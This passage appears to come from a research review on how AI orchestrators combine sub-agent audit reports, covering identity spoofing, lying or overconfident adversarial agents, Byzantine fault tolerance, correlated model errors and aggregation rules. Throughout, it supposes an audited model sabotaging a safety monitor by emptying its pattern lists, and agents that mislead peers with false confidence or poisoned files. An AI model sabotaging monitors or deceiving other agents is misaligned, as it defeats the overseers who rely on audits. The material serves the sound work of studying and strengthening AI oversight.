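Mao and colleagues tried three defenses with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. The first replaced the sub-agents' names with neutral letters. The second kept the names and certified that they were genuine. The third required a fresh, read-only check of the evidence before every action that changed something. The table gives the final harm scores, where lower is better.

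| Defense | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide identities | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Certify identities | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Hiding identities was the most consistent defense across the study's eight measures, improving 20 of 24 scores. The orchestrator missed fewer security risks under every harness and revised its judgments more readily, but final harm rose slightly under two of the three harnesses. Certification increased harm under all three, probably because it made the names more persuasive without improving the advice. A certificate can prove which model wrote a report, but that model may still have read a poisoned file.

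Checking before acting improved six of the eight measures under OpenCode and Pi, but only two under OpenClaw. The orchestrator could see a safer response in 20.0% of OpenClaw tasks, compared with 65.6% under OpenCode, so the checks had fewer safer responses to use. The checks also more than doubled the time per task under OpenCode, from 153 to 341 seconds. The results for the defenses don't include the rate of acting on contradicted advice, so it is unknown whether any of them would lower that rate from 72.0%.

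### One liar, or one member who knows

In August 2026 Anthropic reported two experiments that test for opposite mistakes. In the first, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions about something it can't observe, such as which of two routes is faster. It relies on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the listener that a source might be unreliable. Since the reports overlap, the liar eventually contradicts honest scouts, and a careful listener can work out whom to ignore.

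Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies, one that averages every report and one that drops a scout as soon as two others contradict it. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the accuracy of the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better. These results are encouraging for orchestrators, which also receive several reports and may get no warning. But the listener had many rounds to build up a track record, and an audit may offer only one round.

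The second experiment is a hidden-profile task like the evacuation problem from Li and colleagues, in which the shared facts mislead and only one member knows each decisive fact. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models chose it 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

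Human groups have the same weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found people discuss facts they share much more than facts only one of them knows. To make sure a task tests for this weakness rather than general difficulty, Li and colleagues suggest that a single agent should solve it at least 80% of the time with all the facts, and at most about 20% of the time with only its own share.

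Anthropic's groups were made up of peers, with no orchestrator to decide for them. A group could fail because the member with the decisive fact never mentioned it, or because the others heard it and kept their view. An orchestrator that received every fact would be more like the single agent, which hardly ever failed, but one that received only the four recommendations would see three votes against one.

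A general increase in skepticism can't fix both problems. Suppose an orchestrator accepts a lone dissenting report with probability $p$, whatever the report contains, and a fraction $q$ of lone dissenters are right. Its accuracy in these cases is

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p).$$

Lowering $p$ protects it from liars and makes it ignore more members who know something the others don't. The best it can do is to believe every dissenter when $q$ is above one half and none when it is below. To do better, it needs a higher probability of acceptance for dissenters who are right ($p_1$) than for those who are wrong ($p_0$), which gives an accuracy of

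$$qp_1 + (1-q)(1-p_0).$$

The two experiments suggest one way to tell these dissenters apart. The lying scout contradicts what other scouts observed, while the member with the decisive fact contradicts only what the others concluded without seeing that fact. A sub-agent with a transcript of sabotage is like that member if the other four looked elsewhere and found nothing.

When a missed hazard could cause serious harm, an orchestrator should be willing to act on a dissenting sub-agent's warning even if it is probably wrong, since a small chance of a hazard can justify holding a release. But it shouldn't trust every warning, because each false alarm takes up reviewers' time, and they may start to ignore the warnings.

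Warning agents about malicious peers can make them less likely to agree, even when all of them are honest. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of agents try to agree on a number, with nothing at stake. Telling honest Qwen3-14B agents that some members might be malicious cut their rate of successful agreement from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Anthropic points out that human institutions place conditions on trust. A court discounts testimony from an interested party but will hear a lone witness, and concern for reputation discourages lying. AI agents have few equivalent safeguards. According to Anthropic, the models understand in the abstract that a consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but they don't act on this unless prompted.

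### What Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proves how large a group must be to guarantee agreement when some members are unreliable. In the paper, generals must agree on a plan by messenger, but some of them are traitors. A traitor can do anything, including telling different generals different things, which engineers call a Byzantine fault. The loyal generals can be sure of agreeing despite $f$ traitors only if there are at least $3f+1$ generals in total.

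The case of three generals shows why. A commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 says the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell which of them is lying, so he must attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants act differently by sending them opposite orders. The result extends to larger groups because any method that let $3f$ generals cope with $f$ traitors would also solve the case of three, with each of the three playing the part of $f$ generals.

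Adding a fourth general solves the problem when there is only one traitor. The lieutenants tell each other what order they received, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies about a loyal commander's order, each of the other two has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants all have the same set of reports and make the same choice.

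By this rule, five sub-agents could tolerate one arbitrary fault and seven could tolerate two. But the rule is for getting several decision-makers to agree, and a centralized team has only one. To tolerate $f$ faults, $2f+1$ sub-agents are enough if they all report to a single trustworthy orchestrator and the honest ones all give the same correct answer, because those answers then form a majority. In the five-agent audit, the honest sub-agents don't all give the same answer, so a majority rule would throw out the one report of sabotage. Lamport and colleagues show how to guarantee agreement, but they don't define what counts as a bad plan.

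Several of the classical assumptions also fail for language models. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes deterministic, verifiable behavior and a fixed, known number of faulty members. The table compares the main assumptions with what can happen in an orchestrated team.

| Classical assumption | With language-model agents |
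|---|---|
| Every message arrives as sent | The harness may deliver a summary perfectly after the sub-agent has left out the hazard |
| The receiver knows who sent it | A displayed identity can be false, as in TrustFork |
| The receiver can detect a missing message | In one TrustFork run, a usage limit cut off a safety inspection and the work went ahead without it |
| Loyal members follow the procedure exactly | A model may not do what its prompt asks |
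| No more than $f$ members are faulty | Harmful instructions can spread between agents, and honest agents can share an error |

Experiments confirm the problem with following the procedure. In Berdoz and colleagues' study, only 41.6% of groups reached valid agreement when no member was faulty. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had 15 honest agents try to agree on a whole number while other agents worked against them. In theory, the group can still agree with seven such agents present. With two, it agreed in 80%, 10% and 0% of trials at three settings of the model's randomness.

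Anand and Pappas then added a few lines of ordinary code that sorted the proposals and removed the two highest and two lowest before the honest agents saw them. The groups then agreed in every trial at all three settings. The study used a small model and only ten trials per setting, but the result illustrates that a guarantee applies to a procedure, which a harness can run more reliably than a prompted model can. The filter suits this game because any number is an acceptable answer. In an audit, it would remove the one alarming severity rating along with the errors.

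### Confidence as a guide

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, AAAI, 2026) applies Byzantine fault tolerance to language models and reports reliable answers from groups in which six of seven agents were faulty, far more than the classical limit allows. The method gives each agent a confidence score. An agent adopts a neighbor's answer if the neighbor is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. In the paper's worked example, the group chooses the answer of one agent with a confidence of 0.656 over a wrong answer shared by six agents with a confidence of 0.005 each.

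An orchestrator needs this when only a minority of its sub-agents are right, but the test was much easier than one with deliberately deceptive agents. The "malicious" agents were weaker models that made mistakes without trying to deceive, such as GPT-3.5-turbo beside GPT-4o-mini. Each test had only ten questions, which the researchers chose because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. The results don't break the classical limit, because the faulty agents never deliberately misreported their confidence.

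Accuracy also depended on where the confidence score came from. When agents stated their own confidence, the groups got 90% to 100% of the math questions right but only 20% to 40% on a safety test. When confidence was estimated from the model's internal activity, the groups scored 100% on both. This second method needs access to the model's internals and must be trained on questions with known answers, which are scarce in sabotage audits.

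*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method with one adversarial agent among seven, which gave poor answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. On 30 commonsense questions, with all agents connected to each other, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. Stronger models were also vulnerable. Four GPT-5.6-Sol agents solved every problem in a contest math set when working alone, but only 10% after exchanging answers with three such adversarial agents.

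In Lee and colleagues' alternative, agents ignore what a sender says about itself. Each agent scores the content of the answers it receives and discards a limited number of those that score lower than its own answer. With this rule, the GPT-5.6-Sol agents still solved 93% of the problems after exchanging answers. The experiments used groups of seven or nine agents without tools and tested only one kind of lie.

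The method depends on the receiver judging well, and Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent could reject correct answers and keep its own wrong ones. On a math problem, a capable agent can check an answer by reworking the solution. An orchestrator can't check as directly whether a model is a saboteur, but if it can access the code a sub-agent cites, it can check whether the monitor's functions now return empty lists.

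## Why agreement among sub-agents is weak evidence

Sub-agents can also agree and all be wrong. If five auditors report that the safety monitor works, the orchestrator has no conflict to resolve, and it may take their agreement as confirmation. For the same reason, it may side with four sub-agents against one. Whether it should side with the majority depends on how often the sub-agents make the same mistakes.

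### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises as $n$ grows and approaches 1. With five agents that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. All five are wrong only 0.03% of the time, so about one unanimous verdict in a thousand is wrong.

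An audit can violate both conditions of the theorem. When $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each searcher finds real sabotage 42% of the time, as in one row of the earlier table, a majority of five independent searchers finds it 35% of the time. If each finds it 13% of the time, a majority finds it 1.8% of the time.

The other condition, independence, means that once you know the right answer, learning that one agent was wrong doesn't change the probability that another was. Keeping the agents apart doesn't guarantee independence, because five copies of one model that never exchange a message could still all mistake the monitor's empty pattern lists for harmless placeholders.

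### A shared cause of error

Suppose that in 60% of cases, the five agents all give the same answer because of something they share, such as a misleading comment in the code or a habit learned in training. That answer is right 80% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, they answer independently. Each agent is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right with probability $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.942 = 0.857$, compared with 0.942 if the agents always answered independently.

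| | Independent errors | One shared draw in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 94.2% | 85.7% |
| All five are wrong | 0.03% | 12.0% |
| A unanimous verdict is wrong | 0.1% | 16.4% |

The majority's accuracy falls by 8.5 percentage points, while unanimous errors become about 375 times as common. An evaluator who tracked only that accuracy would see a modest decline and could miss how unreliable unanimous agreement had become.

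In this model, a four-to-one majority is right 98.5% of the time, more often than a unanimous one, because the agents can disagree only when they answer independently. Real agents don't switch so cleanly between sharing one answer and answering independently, and their unanimous verdicts are usually more accurate than split ones. But unanimous verdicts can still be much less accurate than the jury theorem implies.

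A shared cause can also change a release decision. In the earlier example with a 42% detection rate, five clean reports lowered the probability of sabotage from 10% to 0.8%. If the searchers share a draw 60% of the time, the same reports lower it only to 4.1%. That is above the earlier 2% threshold, so the company should hold the release.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A formula from survey statistics converts $n$ correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

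$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the agents are always wrong on the same items. The formula follows from the variance of an average of $n$ votes, which is $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+(n-1)\rho\right)$ if each vote has variance $\sigma^2$. $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance. In the shared-draw example $\rho$ is 0.6, so the five agents are equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes. Adding more agents could never raise this above $1/\rho$, or about 1.7.

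*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation of independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges would be wrong about 0.02% of the time.

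Some of these items are ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't share. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed with each other, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

The effective number doesn't measure accuracy. On another test, Kohli's panel had to choose the better of two responses. Its effective number was slightly lower (2.0), but it was right 92.7% of the time. The formula also uses only correlations between pairs, so you can't use it to calculate how often the whole panel will be wrong together.

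A panel can be accurate even when its effective number of votes is low. In *SynthAVE*, a study at Amazon, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) combined seven models with three prompts to make 21 judges, which checked whether product descriptions supported statements such as "color: silver". The judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet their majority was more accurate than any single judge. An expert checked 100 of their unanimous verdicts and overturned none.

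That is much better than Kohli's 9.1%, although zero in 100 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. Each of the 100 verdicts also matched the label from the process that had created the product description. That process had deliberately made some values right and others wrong, so its label is probably stronger evidence than another judge's agreement would be. The task was also easier than judging whether a model is a saboteur. An evaluator can't assume that unanimity in an audit will be as reliable as it was at Amazon.

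### Evidence that models share errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing among the wrong answers at random would give 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of that trend, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

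The same study found that a model acting as a judge overrates less accurate models, especially those from its own company. The judge marks a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. Sub-agents may therefore overlook errors made by an audit target that runs on the same model as they do.

Voting is less reliable when models make the same mistakes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models' majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

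Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting doesn't help. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was 74.6%, so it was a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, though picking out a correct minority is a separate problem.

Judges with different designs may still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. The judges graded essays, chatbot replies and other work against written criteria. When a decision model called Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent.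 For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Neither more reasoning nor more expensive models removed the overlap.

Some of these errors may be differences in standards. On most of the sets that used a graded scale, Jev and the language models scored the work lower than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that nobody had written down. The same thing could happen in an audit if every sub-agent used a narrower definition of sabotage than the company intended. They would all agree that the model was harmless, and adding more sub-agents wouldn't help.

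Copies of one model can behave very similarly. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

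These are anecdotes about choices, and Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because their contexts will differ. But auditors also choose which files to open and which prompts to try. Five copies of an auditor with the same instructions may make the same choices, so five clean reports could cover little more than one.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers encountered this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the versions decides each output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project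 with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once.

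Supporters of N-version programming objected that better development methods would have given a different result. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a NASA-led study with 20 programs had also rejected independence. They added that they had never claimed voting was useless. In their experiment, voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004.

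Many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs. Two programmers could therefore make different mistakes and still write programs that failed on the same input. By analogy, an orchestrator shouldn't assume that two sub-agents are independent just because they give different reasons for the same verdict.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They collected 48 programs, written with five coding tools in three programming languages, that passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs had the same geometric error, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains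 them.

Voting among three programs cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for 56% of all failures. Without it, a single program would have averaged about 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members failed on the same inputs. Voting therefore works well against an error that only one agent makes, but it can't correct an error that most of them share.

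### Does variety restore independence?

An evaluator could try to reduce shared errors by making the sub-agents different. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 12 models, five programming languages and three prompt styles on 224 coding problems. They calculated how much a vote among three programs would gain if failures were independent, then measured how much of that gain the vote achieved.

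*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied pairs of open models that judged the same claims and measured false agreement, where both models accept a false claim. Its results in the table come from simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity.

| What varied | What the researchers measured | Same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Nogueira and colleagues) | Share of the possible gain from voting | 27% | 44% |
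| Programming language (Nogueira and colleagues) | Share of the possible gain from voting | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt (Nogueira and colleagues) | Share of the possible gain from voting | 41% | 44% |
| Model family (Gorbett and colleagues) | Correlation between errors | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Model family (Gorbett and colleagues) | False agreement, as a share of false claims | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Mixing models helps somewhat, and changing the prompt does very little. In a study by Scarinci and colleagues, panels of three judges were right 91.8% of the time when they used three model families with one prompt each, and 89.9% when they used one family with three prompts. In Kohli's study, rewording the prompt left the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes, and asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9. The two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies.

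Gorbett and colleagues explain why a lower correlation can make so little difference. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two auditors each accept the false claim "this model is safe" 20% of the time when the model is a saboteur. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%. Using a second auditor from another model family can increase false agreement if that auditor is weaker. If it accepts the claim 30% of the time, both auditors accept it 10.8% of the time, even with the correlation lowered to 0.26.

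This may be why mixed teams often fail to beat their best member. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the most reliable pair of models solved 97% of problems, while the stronger of the two solved 98% alone. But finding the best model requires cases with known answers. Without them, using a mixed team at least avoids relying entirely on one model that might be a bad choice.

It is unclear whether better models will share fewer errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues found more overlap among accurate models, while Nogueira and colleagues found less, apparently because strong models avoid simple mistakes that weak ones share. The first study counted identical wrong answers and the second counted failures on the same tests, so both results could be right. Nogueira and colleagues also report more overlap on edge cases, which would be worrying for safety work, but their measure grows with the number of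 tests, and they had about twice as many tests for edge cases, so the real increase was probably modest.

None of these studies isolates the effect of giving agents different tools. Ron and colleagues provide the closest evidence. Among pairs of programs that both had failures, 65% of pairs from the same coding tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools. However, all the tools worked from the same specification, and changing the tool usually meant changing the model too.

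Different tools should help more when they give sub-agents different evidence. One auditor could read the monitor's code while another feeds the monitor a deceptive transcript and checks whether it raises an alarm. The second would discover that the monitor no longer works, even if the empty lists look innocent. If both reported that it worked, their agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement between two readers of the same code.

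Anthropic has some evidence that copies of one model find different things when they search differently. A coordinated team of Mythos Preview agents found 266 software vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, and separate agents that each searched an assigned area found 21. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets. The sets differed partly because the team also searched outside the assigned areas, but the team still missed nine vulnerabilities that the separate agents found. Varying the assignments may therefore be an easy way to make a set of clean reports more informative.

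### Measuring shared error without an answer key

Ideally, an evaluator would measure how often the sub-agents fail together on known cases. But when joint failures are rare, observing enough of them takes a very large number of tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Known cases of sabotage are also scarce.

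Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that needs no answer key. The evaluator gives each model a claim and its opposite in separate questions. If two models each accept both claims, they must share at least one error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, and the check could certify 2% to 11% as shared errors. The models answered without reasoning first, so current agents would probably do better.

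An orchestrator could use this check by asking its sub-agents separately whether the monitor still detects deception and whether it has stopped. But the check catches only contradictions. If all five auditors mistook the empty lists for placeholders, they would answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and the check would miss their shared error.

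## Voting, judging, rewriting and selecting: how one verdict is made from many

An orchestrator uses an aggregation rule to turn several findings into one verdict. Different rules can produce different verdicts from the same findings. In the audit with one transcript of sabotage and four clean reports, a majority vote clears the model, while a rule that any report of sabotage blocks the release does not.

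### What each rule discards

Some rules return one of the existing answers, and others produce an answer that may differ from all of them. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) calls the first kind a selector and the second a generative aggregator. Either kind can use a judge model's ranking, to decide which answer to keep or to guide the writing of a new one.

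| Rule | What goes in | What comes out | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Each sub-agent's final answer | The most common answer | Reasons, evidence and minority answers |
| Model as judge | Answers, usually with the reasoning behind them | A ruling, score or ranking | Often the number of sub-agents behind each answer |
| Selection | The candidates and a ranking | One candidate, unchanged | Anything correct in the other candidates |
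| Synthesis | The candidates, or summaries of them | A new text | Details the writer omits, and often who reported what |
| Fixed program | Findings in a set format | A verdict or list that the code computes | Anything the format has no field for |

Voting works only if answers can match exactly, and two long audit reports never will. The orchestrator would first have to reduce each report to "hazard" or "no hazard", so it would discard the transcript before counting the votes.

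Voting in stages can overturn the majority verdict. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, asks how much a branch lead, an agent that collects a group's votes, must pass upward to preserve that verdict. Suppose nine sub-agents work in three groups of three. In two groups, one sub-agent reports a hazard and two don't. In the third, all three report it. Five of the nine have reported a hazard, but if each lead passes on only its group's verdict, the orchestrator receives two verdicts of "no hazard" and one of "hazard". Passing on the vote counts would prevent this.

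More elaborate formulas also use patterns in how the models' answers relate to each other. But the ones in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) assume that models err independently given the right answer, which isn't true of real models.

### The same answers under different rules

Most comparisons of agent teams change the agents, their communication and the rule for choosing the final answer at once, so a better score doesn't show which change helped. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by applying different rules to the same 81,390 stored sets of answers to 16,278 questions. Majority voting chose the right answer 63.8% of the time. Rules that combined each answer's frequency with a judge's ranking of the reasoning did so about 70.9% of the time, mainly by choosing correct answers that were less common than a wrong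 one.

The judge was less useful on questions that models rarely answered correctly. Ji and colleagues measured how often it ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. On questions that models almost never got right, it did worse than guessing. It reached half of its eventual advantage over guessing on questions where about 15% of attempts were correct. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it reached that halfway point when 29% of attempts were correct for multiple-choice questions and 37% for open ones.

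The pattern remained when the judge saw exactly two correct and six wrong candidates for every question, so it was not simply the result of seeing too few correct ones. Hard questions therefore seem to produce wrong reasoning that looks as good as the right reasoning. If the same is true of audits, a judge that reads only the sub-agents' arguments will be least reliable on hazards that few sub-agents can find.

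Discussion was a poor substitute for a better way of choosing the final answer. On 2,450 medical questions, Ji and colleagues compared a vote among five separate answers with an "open committee", whose members reviewed each other's signed answers. The committee used about twice as many tokens as the vote and was 1.1 percentage points more accurate. When the most common answer was wrong but at least one agent was right, the committee still reported the most common answer 73.3% of the time. A board that pooled the agents' arguments anonymously did so 59.6% of the time.

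### Comparing traces where they diverge

A judge that reads several complete traces has to find the step that matters among many that don't. AgentAuditor, a system that Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, finds the points of disagreement first. It works as follows:

1. A program splits each agent's trace into short steps.
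2. It inserts the traces one at a time into a tree. A step that closely resembles one already at that point joins it, and any other step starts a new branch. Ten agents with the same reasoning therefore produce one path instead of ten.
3. At each fork, the system assembles the steps that the branches share and the next few steps of each branch.
4. A language model, called the auditor, picks the better branch. Its instructions tell it to check facts and arithmetic, logic, the terms of the question and any added assumptions.
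5. The system follows that branch to the next fork and repeats the comparison until it reaches an answer. It can also keep several branches open, in case an early choice was wrong.

In the paper's example, three agents calculate how many pizzas Kate should buy for six friends. Each friend eats six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so the correct answer is three of each. One agent adds the two kinds of slices together before converting them to pizzas, and another counts Kate as a seventh eater. Both traces read well as a whole, but the errors stand out when the auditor compares the steps where the traces depart from the correct solution.

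The table shows how often each method gave the right answer on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and AMC (competition problems). The "re-solver" is a model that solves the problem from scratch.

| Method | GSM8K, majority correct | GSM8K, minority correct | AMC, majority correct | AMC, minority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary judge | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
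| Re-solver | 76.9% | 34.7% | 75.0% | 3.6% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

Voting is by definition right whenever the majority is correct and wrong whenever only a minority is. Another method beats it only by getting more of the minority-correct cases right than it gets majority-correct cases wrong. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor gets 2.7% of the majority-correct cases wrong and 65.4% of the minority-correct ones right, so it beats voting if there is more than one minority-correct case for every 24 majority-correct ones. The ordinary judge gets 10.4% of the majority-correct cases wrong and only 6.7% of the minority-correct ones right, so it would need more than three minority-correct cases for every two majority-correct ones.

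The AMC result is weaker evidence. The rates of 72.7% and 81.8% equal 8 and 9 out of 11, so the tree may have beaten the ordinary judge there by only one problem.

Part of AgentAuditor's advantage comes from training. A model that sees how many agents support each branch tends to prefer the popular one, even when its evidence is weaker. Yang and colleagues collected forks where one branch led to the right answer and another to a wrong one, then trained the auditor to prefer the first. They included forks where the majority was right as well as forks where it was wrong, and varied the order of the branches, so that neither popularity nor position gave the answer away. The training scores each possible choice $y$ by how much more likely the auditor has become to make it:

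$$r(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

It then minimizes a loss, which is the average of $-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\big)$ over the collected forks.

Here $x$ is the material from the fork, $y_w$ is the choice of the correct branch and $y_l$ the choice of the wrong one. $\pi_\theta$ is the auditor in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the auditor close to the original model. The loss falls as the auditor becomes more likely than the original model to pick the correct branch over the wrong one. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that a model trained to combine solutions needs a careful balance of easy and hard cases to learn to recover correct minority answers without abandoning correct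 majority answers.

AgentAuditor's structure helps even without training. On TriviaQA's factual questions, voting scored 59.9%, an ordinary judge 58.5%, an untrained AgentAuditor 60.9% and a trained one 63.4%. But in 76% of the TriviaQA cases that voting got wrong, none of the three agents had the right answer, so no method of choosing among their answers could have helped. The share was 83% on MuSiQue, where questions require combining several facts.

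All these tests used models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, and on GSM8K the gain over voting shrank to less than one point with the strongest model. The auditor compares only what the agents wrote, and Yang and colleagues warn that locally plausible errors may be hard to detect without outside evidence. They also warn that a structured audit can look more reliable than a vote and lead people to trust it too much.

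### When to overrule a majority

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict whether the majority is wrong from the way agents argue. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) answered 1,754 questions separately, then debated each one for two rounds. They ended up split two to one on 39.1% of the questions, and the minority was right in 25.5% of those splits. A perfect rule for choosing between the two sides would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

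He and colleagues trained a set of decision trees on 22 features of the debate to estimate the chance that the minority is right, instead of asking another language model who was right. The system overrules the majority only if that chance exceeds a threshold. Ten features describe the agents' behavior, such as who endorsed whose reasoning and whether the minority kept its position and offered new arguments. Four describe the votes, and eight are GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments.

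The researchers scored each method by its net gain over voting, which is the number of times it correctly overturned the vote minus the number of times it wrongly did, divided by the number of questions.

| Method | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Net gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o as judge, reading the full debate | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
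| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

The judge found more of the cases where the minority was correct, but it also overruled many correct majorities. He et al. attribute this to blind spots the judge shares with the debaters. Their own system still gained 1.43 points without GPT-4o's ratings.

The 1.71-point gain is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each of the six question sets using the same predictions on which they reported the gain. The best single threshold for all six gave a gain of 1.08 points. The result still fits with what Ji and colleagues found. In both studies, the better rule used the majority's answer as evidence and departed from it selectively.

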